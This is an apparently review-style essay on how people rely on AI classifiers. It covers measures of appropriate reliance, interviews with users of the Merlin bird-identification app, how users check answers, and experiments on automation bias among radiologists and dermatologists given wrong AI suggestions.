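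Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, often recruited online for tasks they had no particular knowledge of, and seven used a simulated AI. Most measured people in a single session. It would be risky to assume that a radiologist with years of experience, or a birder who has used the same app every weekend, would produce similar ratios.

### Judging the choice or the outcome

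The measures so far judge users by whether an output turned out to be right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects that this blames people for sensible choices. A patient who goes to the best doctor in the world and has an unlucky result did not choose badly. The paper also describes two loan applications identical in every recorded detail. The AI predicts that both borrowers will repay, but only one does. Accepting the prediction then counts as appropriate in one case and as over-reliance in the other, although nobody could have told the two apart. The same could happen with two toad photos that show no difference between the species.

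Fok and Weld prefer to judge the user's strategy. They consider reliance appropriate if she accepts an output when she should expect the AI to do better than she would, and rejects it otherwise. What she should expect depends on what she knows. If she knows only her own track record and the AI's, she should always follow whichever is better, so she can't do better than that one alone. She can do better if she recognises the kind of case, as an experienced photographer does when overriding automatic exposure in snow. She can also use the output itself. If a classifier rarely raises false alarms, she can accept its flags and spend her time on the scans it didn't flag.

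The user in the example does worse by this standard. She overruled the AI on nine images where either she or the AI was right, and she was right on only three of them. Unless she had some sign of which three, she should have deferred to the AI. Always accepting its answer would have given her an RSR of zero but a better score.

But a strategy can only be judged by its results over many cases. One wrong acceptance may be bad luck. If a user accepts wrong answers as readily as right ones over hundreds of images, she is not telling them apart, although the images may have given her no way to do so. No one can know that an app is better on ducks than on gulls without checking its answers on both. Schemmer and colleagues do not expect anyone to score 1 on both ratios, since nobody can detect random errors. A low ratio is best read as a description of what happened, which doesn't settle whether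 the user was at fault.

Even perfect reliance does not guarantee a good result. Fok and Weld imagine an image classifier that is right only 10% of the time and two people, Avery and Blake, who rely on it perfectly because they can always tell when it is right. With its help, Avery's accuracy rises from 80% to 82% and Blake's from 50% to 55%, so a hospital would much rather employ Avery.

### Comparing the user with an ideal one

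To find out how much of a poor result is the user's doing, one can compare her with someone who makes the best possible use of the same information. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, do this with decision theory. They define a user's *reliance level* as the probability that her final answer $a$ is the AI's answer $y^{AI}$ when that differs from her own first answer $y^{H}$:

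$$\gamma = \Pr\left[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}\right]$$

In Guo and colleagues' framework, an ideal user sees the case, the human's answer and the AI's, and picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. A real user over-relies if she follows the AI more often than the ideal user does, and under-relies if she follows it less often. Guo and colleagues split her shortfall in payoff into two parts. *Reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss* comes from following it on the wrong cases.

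An ideal user, who can always tell whether she or the AI is right, would score 94 on the 100 images, missing only the six that both the user and the AI got wrong. She would follow the AI in 24 of the 33 disagreements. The user in the example also followed it 24 times, 18 times rightly and 6 times wrongly. Her reliance level therefore matches the ideal, and the whole 12-image gap between her score of 82 and the ideal 94 is discrimination loss. Telling her to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would not address the problem. If she had picked the 24 images at random, she would have scored about 81.

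If the images instead offer no clue about who is right, the ideal user would follow the AI in all 33 disagreements and score 85, and the real user would be under-relying. Researchers rarely know how much a careful person could have seen in an image, so Guo and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound for the ideal score. They calculate the upper bound as if the details of every case revealed the answer, which makes it generous.

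Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer logic questions from a law-school admission test with an AI's help, and suspected that over-reliance had limited the benefit of explanations. Participants did follow the AI more often than an ideal user would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, about fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained almost nothing from their answers, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and AI doing better together than the AI alone.

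The method can also weight mistakes by how serious they are, whereas the ratios count every image equally. For a forager, accepting a wrong "edible" is far more dangerous than rejecting a right one. However, Guo and colleagues' ideal user can choose only between her first answer and the AI's. A birder who disagrees with an app may look again and realise that the bird is a third species.

### Counting the same evidence twice

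Users can also misjudge how much the AI adds to what they already know. Suppose cancer and no cancer start out equally likely, and a radiologist and a classifier each estimate the odds of cancer at four to one. The combined odds are sixteen to one (94%) if they used separate evidence, but still four to one (80%) if both reacted to the same bright spot. Treating shared evidence as independent is called *correlation neglect*.

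Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, built a model that separates this mistake from a lack of trust. The person's evidence and the AI's each consist of many small cues, and the *overlap* $\lambda$ is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. She adds up the two sets of evidence, expressed as log-odds $\ell_H$ and $\ell_A$, with a weight on each:

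$$\hat{\ell} = w_H \ell_H + w_A \ell_A$$

If the user and the AI have the same amount of evidence, the ideal weight for each is $1/(1+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ measures how much of their evidence overlaps. This weight falls from 1 when nothing overlaps to 1/2 when everything does, so that shared evidence counts only once. In the model, *awareness* is how much of the overlap the user allows for, and *trust* is a factor that scales the weight the user gives the AI.

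A weak AI can make a person less accurate if she ignores the overlap between its evidence and hers. If she sees ten cues and the AI sees only two of them, adding its opinion to hers doubles the weight of those two. When they mislead, they more easily outweigh the other eight. With an overlap of 90% and full trust, any AI with less than 80% as much evidence as the person lowers her accuracy. If she gives the AI only half the weight, the threshold falls to 60%. Trusting an AI too little can therefore protect someone who ignores overlap, and raising her trust to the "correct" level may make her less accurate.

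Kong and colleagues used data from chatbot tasks, not images. People answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, two language models from 2024. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%, although they gave the AI only about 29% of the ideal weight. GPT-4o alone scored 88%, compared with 85% for people using it. In a simulation that chose the answer more likely to be correct whenever the person and the AI disagreed, accuracy rose by 2.6 points with GPT-4o but fell by 1.4 points with the weaker Llama model. The fall with Llama was perhaps because the real participants could also read and judge the model's reasoning.

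The model estimates trust fairly precisely but awareness of overlap only loosely. The data rule out complete neglect of overlap but little else, because the overlap was small, about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. A radiologist and a classifier given the same mammogram may well share far more evidence, so correlation neglect could matter more there. Kong and colleagues suggest applying the model to radiologists reading X-rays with and without AI, which would require the separate and combined judgements of radiologist and AI, along with the true diagnoses.

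## How users of a bird identification app decide: the Merlin interviews

In the summer of 2022, Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 people who already used Merlin to identify birds they had seen or heard. By contrast, most experiments on reliance measure novices in a single session, on a task they did not choose. The interviews were meant to find out which features affect trust, whereas most earlier studies had picked one feature in advance, such as an explanation or a confidence score, and measured its effect.

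### Twenty users

The researchers advertised on a birding forum, in conservation chat groups, in chat groups at their own university, and on Twitter, where they also wrote to people who had tweeted about Merlin. From the replies they picked people who differed as much as possible in their knowledge of birds and of AI.

| | Little knowledge of AI | Some knowledge of AI | Uses, studies or works with AI daily |
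|---|---|---|---|
| New to birds | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A few years of birding | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Long experience or bird-related work | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Nineteen of the 20 participants used Merlin at least once a week. Two did not know that it uses AI. The interviews took place by video in July and August and lasted about an hour each. The interviewers said they had no connection with Merlin's developers, which may have made it easier for participants to criticise the app.

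To analyse the interviews, Kim and colleagues first read five transcripts and noted what seemed important. They then looked for a theory that fitted, chose Mayer's model of trust, and used it to code all 20 transcripts. They distinguished general trust from two kinds of decision, *adoption* (choosing to use a system for a given task) and *acceptance* (taking a particular output as correct). They matched adoption to the point in Mayer's model where the truster takes a risk, and acceptance to the later point where the truster evaluates the outcome. The second match is loose, because a birder who accepts a wrong name and reports it is taking a risk at that moment and may never see an outcome to evaluate.

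Kim and colleagues also asked whether "trust" was the right word for an attitude to a free bird app. Eleven participants said they felt disappointed or frustrated when Merlin failed, or cared a lot about identifying birds correctly, and two worried that false records could harm science or conservation. Eight said they lost nothing material, but three of these were also among the eleven. The other five mentioned no disappointment either, so by the researchers' definitions they may have had confidence in Merlin rather than trust.

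### Why they trusted Merlin

Participants judged Merlin's ability mainly by their own experience, and most thought it was right nine or ten times out of ten. One participant was disappointed with the photo feature, and another said the sound feature often made mistakes. Kim and colleagues did not measure accuracy themselves, but they considered the majority's estimate reasonable because a developer had said in 2016 that the photo feature was about 90% accurate on good photos.

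A later field test measured Merlin's accuracy for sound. In 2023 Brooke Goodman and staff at the Schoodic Institute, a research centre in Maine, ran 144 paired counts in which a person and Merlin surveyed the same birds. *Humans outperform Merlin Sound ID in field-based point-count surveys* reports that 86% of Merlin's identifications were correct, compared with 92% of the human ones, so the interview participants' estimate was slightly too high for sound. However, Merlin made only 222 detections, while the people made 382. A user may notice a wrong name on the list but has little chance of noticing that a bird is missing, so people who judge the app by experience will tend to overlook its most common failure.

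Three participants who were new to birds said they could not judge the app's accuracy. One said the app had been perfect as far as they knew, but that they would not have recognised a mistake. Another reasoned that an app with so many users was probably accurate.

Participants judged Merlin's integrity by its developer. Fourteen knew that the Cornell Lab of Ornithology had made the app, and the lab's reputation reassured them. None of the participants knew how Merlin worked, since Cornell had not published the details, so they relied on the developer's reputation in place of knowledge of what Lee and See call process.

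Participants believed in Merlin's benevolence mostly because of the birding community, which one described as a place where everybody tries to be accurate. Others contrasted Merlin with advertising or voice assistants that might be listening to them. Few worried that Merlin might collect their location, and two hoped that someone would use their data for science.

Few other identification apps give users these reasons to trust them. Truong and Van der Wal (2024), in *Exploring the landscape of automated species identification apps*, found 250 such apps, of which only seven had support from an academic institution. About three quarters of the apps charged money, as did 90% of the mushroom apps. But five of the academic apps account for about a third of downloads. Still, a forager with a paid mushroom app usually has no academic institution like Cornell to trust, and the app's maker has a commercial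 motive.

Mayer's model also includes a general propensity to trust. Kim and colleagues did not observe its influence, but they do not conclude that it is unimportant. People with a low propensity may never have installed Merlin, or may have stopped using it before the interviews.

### Which answers they accepted

The participants generally trusted Merlin, but many did not accept all its answers. Six described rules of thumb for deciding whether an answer was likely to be right, based on how common the species was locally or how hard it was to identify. One would believe Merlin if it named a common or fairly uncommon bird, but "definitely not" if it named a very rare one. Another was more sceptical when the bird was a female warbler or sparrow, because even ornithologists struggle with small brown birds.

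Others looked for more evidence. Three compared their photo or recording with the reference examples in the app, checking, for instance, whether the bill's shape matched. Some tried to see a bird that Merlin had identified by sound. Some asked other birders, and one found local experts through eBird and wrote to them.

Four participants discarded answers they could not confirm. One of them never added a bird to their records on the strength of Merlin's sound feature alone. If the feature is right 86% of the time, most of the names rejected under this rule are correct. That is sensible for someone who wants a reliable record, but wasteful for someone who is only curious. Many professionals cannot leave a case undecided in this way. A radiologist, for example, has to either recall a woman or clear her.

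Knowledge of birds made a visible difference to who checked the app's identifications. Kim and colleagues cite participants by ID number for each kind of check, so readers can count how many people in each group they mention as having made at least one.

| Participants | Number | Mentioned for at least one check |
|---|---|---|
| New to birds | 7 | 1 |
| A few years of birding | 6 | 6 |
| Long experience or bird-related work | 7 | 5 |
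| Little knowledge of AI | 7 | 4 |
| Some knowledge of AI | 8 | 5 |
| Uses, studies or works with AI daily | 5 | 3 |

The share rises sharply with knowledge of birds but hardly varies with knowledge of AI. Two of the three novices who could not tell whether Merlin was wrong were very familiar with AI. These counts are rough because some participants may have checked answers without mentioning it in the interview. The paper also places one participant in the most experienced group but elsewhere describes that person as knowing little about birds. Moving that person to another group would not change the pattern.

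Some beginners do check the app's answers, however. *Enabling Human-In-The-Loop Interpretability Methods of Machine Learning Models* (Zeng, 2021), a student project at Delft, asked users of bird apps on two internet forums when they doubted an identification. Much like the Merlin users, they distrusted identifications when the bird was outside its normal range or habitat, or when its features did not match. One person who had been watching birds for only two months also compared the app's answers with a field guide and with other people's sightings. Another, in their first year, began by accepting only the answers that a sound app marked "almost certain", and read about those birds later. They learned many songs this way, and sometimes disagreed with the app. People who reply to such a question are probably keener than most beginners, so these cases show only that a novice can check the app's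 answers, given some effort and a good reference.

### Whether their rules of thumb work

The interviewers did not know which birds had been there, so they could not tell whether the participants had accepted the right answers, or calculate anything like Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios. One can still ask whether the participants' rules of thumb are sound.

It makes sense to doubt an identification of a rare bird, because when a species is rare, many reports of it will be false. But if the user has entered the place and date, Merlin's answer already partly accounts for rarity, and a user who then trusts the answer less because the bird is rare may be counting the same evidence twice. A user who never believes a report of a very rare bird will also reject the occasional correct one.

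Audubon's *Merlin Is Magical, but It Still Makes Mistakes* illustrates both problems. The Philadelphia vireo, an uncommon migrant in much of North America, sounds very much like the common red-eyed vireo. Reports of it have increased greatly since birders began using Merlin's sound feature, and volunteers who review eBird records have to work out which are genuine. Yet Merlin's project manager, Drew Weber, thinks birders probably overlooked many Philadelphia vireos in the past, in which case rejecting every report would keep the species undercounted.

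The rule about difficult species is sound only if Merlin struggles with the same birds as people do. It does seem to struggle with the vireos, though partly for a different reason. Merlin analyses sound in three-second pieces, but telling the two songs apart depends on their rhythm over a longer stretch. The short pieces also cause it to mistake mockingbirds for the species they imitate. Some of its other mistakes are less like those people make. Goodman mentions a red squirrel that Merlin identified as a hairy woodpecker, and noisy birdwatchers that it identified as fish crows. A birder who doubts Merlin only on difficult species would have no reason to doubt the woodpecker. Kim and colleagues raise the same concern, citing research in which image models make different mistakes from people, but they could not tell how far it applied to Merlin because they had no access to its models.

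### A sick bird and a game show

In everyday use, no participant described deciding not to use Merlin. It was free and took little effort, and they could always ignore its answer. To see what would happen when more was at stake, the interviewers described two imaginary situations.

In the first scenario, the participant takes a sick bird to a vet who is not sure what species it is, and must decide whether to recommend Merlin so that the vet can choose a treatment. Some would recommend it because they thought it could not hurt to try when neither they nor the vet could identify the bird. One of these thought Merlin would at least not confuse a baby hawk with a chickadee. Another expected it to get "into the right ballpark", but wanted to check the answer against scientific sources because a mistake could lead to the wrong treatment. Two would use Merlin because it was easy or felt like second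 nature.

Others thought the task was too hard for Merlin. One argued that a bird that neither they nor the vet could name must be ambiguous, so Merlin would probably fail too. Another pointed out that sick birds are often young, and young birds are harder to identify. A third, who worked with AI, suspected that Merlin had been trained on few examples of sick birds and might do "something crazy".

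The argument about ambiguous birds is somewhat persuasive, since people name the easy ones themselves before turning to the app. But it depends on the same birds being difficult for both the app and its users. It also depends on how much the users know, since a vet who treats mostly cats and dogs may be puzzled by a fairly ordinary bird.

In the second situation, participants are on a game show where they win or lose money by identifying birds, and they may use only one resource. Several would choose Merlin if they had to answer quickly, say within 30 seconds, but otherwise preferred a field guide or other birders. Four would choose it for sounds, because written descriptions of birdsong help little. If the show displayed a picture, one of these four would rather search the web, since they knew enough to guess the type of bird and then search by colour. A novice preferred Merlin because they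 did not know enough to describe a bird to a search engine. Another participant trusted their own skill in operating the app, a factor that Kim and colleagues say researchers have rarely studied.

Kim and colleagues conclude that people make different adoption decisions when the stakes are high, but their scenarios cannot separate the effect of stakes from the effects of difficulty and lack of choice. In the sick bird scenario, the bird was harder to identify than usual, and in the game show scenario, the rules prevented participants from checking Merlin's answer against a second source. Most of the reasons participants gave concerned what Merlin could do and what else was available, which is good evidence that people weigh an app against the task and the alternatives. The clearest remark about the consequences of a mistake came from the participant who wanted to check the answer for the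 vet, and that person still wanted to use Merlin. The scenarios were also hypothetical, so participants had no sick bird or money at risk.

### How the factors combine

Kim and colleagues sorted everything that seemed to influence trust into three groups: the user, the system and the setting of use. Entries in the same row have no special connection.

| User | System | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of birds | Ability | Difficulty of the task |
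| Ability to assess the app's answers | Integrity | Perceived risks and benefits |
| Ability to assess how good the app is | Benevolence | Other features of the situation |
| Ability to use the app | Popularity | Reputation of the birding community |
| | Familiarity | Reputation of the developers |
| | Ease of use | |

Some entries could go elsewhere in the table. Familiarity, for example, depends on the user as much as on the app. The factors also affect one another, as when Cornell's reputation made people think better of Merlin's integrity. The table does not rank the factors, and its makers do not claim it is complete. It is most useful as a list of factors to ask about before assuming that an app's accuracy will determine how people use it.

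The participant who was wary of female warblers shows how three factors can combine in one decision. Suppose Merlin names a small brown bird in a photo. The birder knows that such birds are hard to identify (user), so they judge this photo to be a difficult case (setting). They compare that difficulty with Merlin's usual performance (system), decide that its answer is less reliable than normal, and ask another birder. A novice with the same photo and answer would not know that the bird is hard to identify, and so would have no particular reason to hesitate.

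Knowledge of birds therefore helps people both recognize when to doubt an answer and resolve the doubt. Kim and colleagues were surprised by how much it mattered. They suggest that researchers had paid such knowledge little attention because most AI products either need no expertise or have only experts as users. Merlin is an expert tool that both experts and beginners use. Knowledge of AI does not appear in the table, even though the researchers had deliberately recruited people who varied in it. Fong and Monroy-Hernández (2022), writing with Kim and others, report that participants in the same interviews were more interested in practical help with identification than in technical details.

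### Beyond twenty keen users

All 20 participants were active users, and the researchers found many of them in places where enthusiasts gather. Less committed users may check the app's identifications much less. Audubon reports that Tim Carney, who reviews eBird records in Maryland, used to question up to 50 reports of uncommon species in a typical migration season. His workload has since grown dramatically, which he attributes to birders who rely on Merlin's sound feature. Other users have reported a plush-crested jay, a South American species, in a Michigan backyard.

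This is consistent with the interviews. Merlin has millions of users, so even if only a small percentage submit its answers unchecked, a few volunteers could receive far more reports than they can handle. Reviewers also see the doubtful reports but not the answers that users rejected. Still, the care these 20 people described may not be typical.

Even these participants may have been less careful than they said, since the birding community expects careful checking. eBird's advice for its 2026 link with Merlin recommends many of the same steps, such as consulting a field guide, looking up a species' expected status and comparing reference photos. It also tells users to keep their own identification if they still disagree with Merlin's. People who know these norms may describe what they try to do, or remember the difficult birds better than the dozens of answers they accepted without thinking.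 A log of what they did in the app would have helped, though it would not record checks made outside the app, such as a look through binoculars.

The interviews also mix photo and sound identification. Some of the most cautious remarks concern sound, as does the later evidence on Merlin's accuracy. Users may doubt sound identifications more because they often cannot see the bird. They can look at a photo again, so the same people might well accept more answers from the photo feature. The four who would use Merlin for sounds on the game show are weak evidence of when people want an image classifier.

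*Say It My Way* (2026) studied blind people who ask an AI assistant questions about images. When they used it to identify things, how much they trusted and checked its answers depended closely on the stakes, which fits the Merlin users' reasoning about the sick bird. It also cites earlier reports that support the worry about newcomers. In those reports, new users of such assistants often trusted them highly and accepted answers without checking until they learned what mistakes to expect.

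The best-known result of the Merlin study is the gap between general trust in the app and acceptance of single answers. Twenty interviews are enough to show that people who trust an app can reject some of its answers, but not that trust has little effect on acceptance. Other evidence suggests that the effect is substantial. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), an experiment in which people judged AI answers to questions about documents, those who reported more trust in the AI also accepted more of its answers, with a correlation of 0.57. The two results are compatible, since a birder who trusts Merlin may accept more of its answers than a sceptical friend does and still reject the jay in Michigan.

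People can also rely heavily on a system they distrust. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) described AI as bad at mathematics and prone to inventing things, but relied on it heavily because it was available at two in the morning, when human experts were not. The Merlin study was very unlikely to find this pattern because it recruited people who liked the app enough to keep using it for fun.

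The finding about knowledge has some support outside birding. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people checked claims in articles with the help of AI. Most wanted the AI to start and a human to decide, but participants who were less comfortable with data were more willing to leave the whole job to the AI. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) gives weaker support. It surveyed people who had briefly tried an AI tool for reviewing research, and 10 of the 23 non-researchers said they highly trusted its summaries without checking them, compared with 12 of the 40 researchers. That difference could easily be chance. Neither study involved images or tested whether teaching people about a subject changes how well they choose which answers to accept.

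Later researchers have mostly added to the Merlin study from other directions instead of repeating it. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which cites the study, reviewed 43 papers from two leading AI ethics conferences, including the one where the Merlin study appeared. It found that researchers still concentrate on technical qualities and say much less about the social circumstances in which people use AI. This supports Kim and colleagues' reason for doing the interviews but does not test their findings.

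The interviews suggest that knowledge of birds matters, so it also matters whether people who use these apps still acquire it. Lundquist, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Birdwatching in the digital age*, point out that the apps take over identification, one of the most basic parts of birdwatching, and question how well their users learn about nature. Five of the Merlin users said they gained knowledge of birds from the app, and the first-year birder in Zeng's project learned songs by following up its answers. These were all people who wanted to learn. One novice in Kim and colleagues' study thought they might someday move on to more expert resources, but found Merlin to be at the right level for now.

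## Whether the user can check the answer

Most of the Merlin users who described checking the app's answers already knew a lot about birds. Novices, who most needed a second opinion, rarely mentioned seeking one. *Verification* is any step a user takes to find out whether a particular output is correct, which is different from judging how good a classifier is overall. A birder may hear from a friend that an app is usually right, but she still won't know whether it has correctly identified the bird in front of her.

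### What a check needs

A check needs evidence that could contradict the answer. Resubmitting the same photo to the same app provides very little, because most classifiers return the same scores for the same image. A forager can learn things her photo did not show by smelling the mushroom or leaving its cap on paper overnight to see the colour of the spores. Examining the photo closely herself is a weaker check than these but better than resubmitting it, because she has only the image the classifier used but may notice different parts of it.

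The user also has to know what the evidence means. In *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, Elnaeem (2026) recommends checks for sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans, to make before they accept an automatic measurement. They should confirm that the software has put its measuring points on the right anatomical landmarks, that it has used the right view of the fetus or the right moment in the heartbeat, and that the number is physically plausible. If in doubt, they should measure by hand. Each step requires knowledge of anatomy but not of how the software works.

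Knowledge of AI may be a poor substitute for being able to check the answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received chatbot suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six written cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The course did not fully protect them from the errors, but the trial cannot show how much it helped because everyone had taken it.

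Checking also takes time, which people are often unwilling to spend. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) gave doctors photos to use for checking. Next to a photo of a skin lesion, the software displayed similar photos with known diagnoses. Doctors took 16.5 seconds on average with these photos, compared with 5.6 seconds with no help. They enlarged fewer of the photos as the experiment went on, and they did not become more accurate.

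How long a check takes depends on the form of the answer. If software marks a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist can look at the spot, but if it marks nothing, she has to search the whole image to check, as she would have without the software. A full written diagnosis is even harder to check. In a trial that Sánchez describes, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on complex written cases and physicians without it scored 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests, though the trial did not test this, that checking such a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching it, so the physicians could not readily tell when to accept the model's advice.

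People usually use a classifier because they lack the knowledge or time to identify what is in an image themselves, and checking its answer requires both. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, concludes that people can safely delegate a task only if they understand it well enough to recognise the machine's errors. By that standard, a beginner should not rely on an app to identify mushrooms.

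### When the user cannot see the image

Blind people who ask an AI assistant to describe photos are the extreme case, because they cannot compare the answer with the picture. A blind cook knows what tomato soup is but cannot see which soup is in the tin, whereas a novice birder can see the bird but does not know which features matter. The cook can often check in other ways, such as shaking the tin, remembering where she put it, or opening it and smelling the contents. None of these helps with an expiry date or the dose printed on a medicine bottle, so for those she has to ask a sighted person or rely on software again.

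Taking a second photo from another angle is only a partial check, because a chatbot can repeat the same mistake, as Kelly and colleagues found. An answer from another company's app is better evidence, as long as that app does not fail on the same photos.

*Say It My Way* mentions newcomers who at first accepted answers without checking them. It would be harsh to call them careless, because some errors are hard to notice. Someone who opens the wrong tin finds out at once, but she may never find out that a description of a stranger's photo was wrong.

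### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

People often propose human oversight for medical AI, assuming that a trained professional will catch the software's errors. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 27 radiologists, who gave each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard grade of how suspicious the image looks that guides follow-up. For each mammogram, they saw a category suggested by what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the program, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

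| Readers | Number | Average experience of mammography | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A reader who gave the correct category despite a wrong suggestion must have rejected the suggestion, so the last column limits how many wrong suggestions each group can have accepted. Inexperienced readers accepted about 80% of the right suggestions and at most 80% of the wrong ones. The second figure may be lower, because some readers may have rejected the suggestion and chosen another wrong category, but the results are consistent with inexperienced readers being completely unable to tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Very experienced readers accepted 82% of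 the right suggestions and at most 55% of the wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart, but they still chose the wrong category for most mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

Beginners were especially likely to follow the program's suggestions when these were too high, which in practice would alarm healthy women. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that beginners gave the program's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill two out of ten. Given those beliefs, it was reasonable for them to follow the program.

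The experiment has well-known weaknesses. The researchers chose the errors, and a real classifier might make errors that are easier or harder to spot. Sánchez points out that real products are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40 and that no patient depended on the answers. It is unclear in which direction the high error rate affected the results. It gave readers more chances to become suspicious, whereas in a clinic a rare error would come after a long run of good suggestions. The readers also never worked without suggestions, so it is unknown how many of the 12 mammograms they would have got wrong anyway. The experiment also included only five very experienced readers. *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, a simulation in Milan, reports a smaller effect. Its six breast radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice about 36% of the time when it came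 without an explanation, and the least experienced were again the most susceptible.

### Cancers that the software did not mark

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) dealt with two of these weaknesses by using a commercial classifier and having people read without it first. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 examinations unaided. Six weeks later they read the same ones with the software's prompts. The set included 14 cancers the software had missed and 14 normal examinations it had wrongly flagged.

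Working alone, the readers found a median of 71% of the cancers that the software missed, but with the software they found 39%. Hospitals keep human readers partly to catch such cancers, and the share they caught fell by nearly half because the software did not flag them.

Of the normal examinations that the software wrongly flagged, the same readers correctly cleared 39% with the software and 21% without it. That fits with a marked spot being easier to check than an unmarked image is to search. The software's scores may also have helped. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram that six of the ten readers marked as suspicious when working alone. The software also marked it, but with scores of only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and only two readers marked it as suspicious when using the software.

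For the missed cancers, the readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47. That difference seems too small to explain most of the drop. A study led by Jessie Gommers, which AuntMinnie covered in *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, may offer a better explanation. Radiologists with AI support looked longer at the areas it flagged and less at the rest of the breast. They detected cancer more accurately overall, but they would give less attention to a cancer in an unflagged area.

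Taib and colleagues' figures do not apply directly to a clinic either. The test was designed so that almost half of the software's outputs were wrong, and participants always did the reading with software second. The study adds to Dratsch and colleagues' work by showing that people with many years of practice can miss cancers they had found before using the software.

### Skin lesions and chest X-rays

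Tschandl and colleagues' main experiment covered a wider range of skill, with 302 participants from 41 countries. More than half were board-certified dermatologists, and the rest were mostly trainees and general practitioners. They sorted skin lesions into seven categories, first alone and then with help. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when the help was the classifier's score for each category. The researchers then altered the scores so that a random wrong diagnosis always scored highest. Among the 155 people in this part of the study, the median change in accuracy went from a gain of 9.5 points to a loss of 6.3, and groups at every level of experience did worse than they had alone.

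The swing of about 16 points is much smaller than the one Dratsch and colleagues found. One likely reason is that these participants had already committed to a diagnosis of their own. (Whether reading order works as a remedy is a matter for the design of oversight.)

Experts in this study differed from other participants mainly in knowing when they needed help. Those who felt sure of their first diagnosis were usually right, and good advice neither helped nor harmed them. Those who felt unsure gained 13.4 points from it. The least experienced participants tended to accept an answer that contradicted their own even when they had felt sure. They changed their first diagnosis in 26% of cases, compared with about 15% for experts.

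*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) is less reassuring about expertise. In the study, 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine, who see chest X-rays often but have less training in them, each reviewed eight X-rays with written advice. For each participant, the advice was wrong on two of the eight. Human experts wrote all of it, but half of the participants believed it came from an AI.

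| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on both cases with wrong advice | 28% | 42% |
| Right on both cases with wrong advice | 28% | 17% |

Radiologists rated the wrong advice clearly lower than the right advice, while the other physicians' ratings differed much less. Yet as many radiologists misdiagnosed both cases with wrong advice as diagnosed both correctly. Some apparently suspected a problem with the advice but still gave the wrong diagnosis. Radiologists also rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but this did not affect their diagnoses. Two cases per person are weak evidence that anyone is susceptible to wrong advice, and some participants would have misdiagnosed them without any advice. Nothing that Gaube and colleagues measured about the physicians, including years of experience, predicted who would be misled.

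### Who gains from assistance

Beginners may be the worst at checking a classifier's answers and still gain the most from using it. If it is much more accurate than they are, they improve just by accepting its answers. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) tested 41 clinicians on skin lesions. With a model's help, accuracy rose by 17% among the least competent clinicians, 12% in the middle group and 6% among the most competent. The clinicians overall were right 80% of the time with the model, and the model alone was right 81% of the time, so they would have done about as well by copying its answers.

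Such gains can bring more false alarms. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* (2026), a review of reviews, found that AI raised generalists' sensitivity from 64.6% to 92.5% but lowered their specificity by 6.3%. Expert dermatologists gained only about two points of sensitivity and kept their specificity. These experiments used curated images. *Man, Machine, or Both?* (2026) points out that someone has already selected, cropped and confirmed the lesions in such tests, which doesn't happen for a doctor in a clinic.

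*AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* (2026) describes the same pattern for broken bones, but comparisons between junior and senior readers are not always sound. A meta-analysis on lung nodules, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (2026), found that sensitivity rose 17 points for junior readers and 11 for senior ones. It warns against comparing the two figures because the senior one comes from a single study and researchers define "junior" differently.

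In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed how 140 radiologists judged 15 possible findings on chest X-rays, with and without AI. The effect of the AI varied a great deal between radiologists, and some did worse with it. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools all failed to predict who would benefit.

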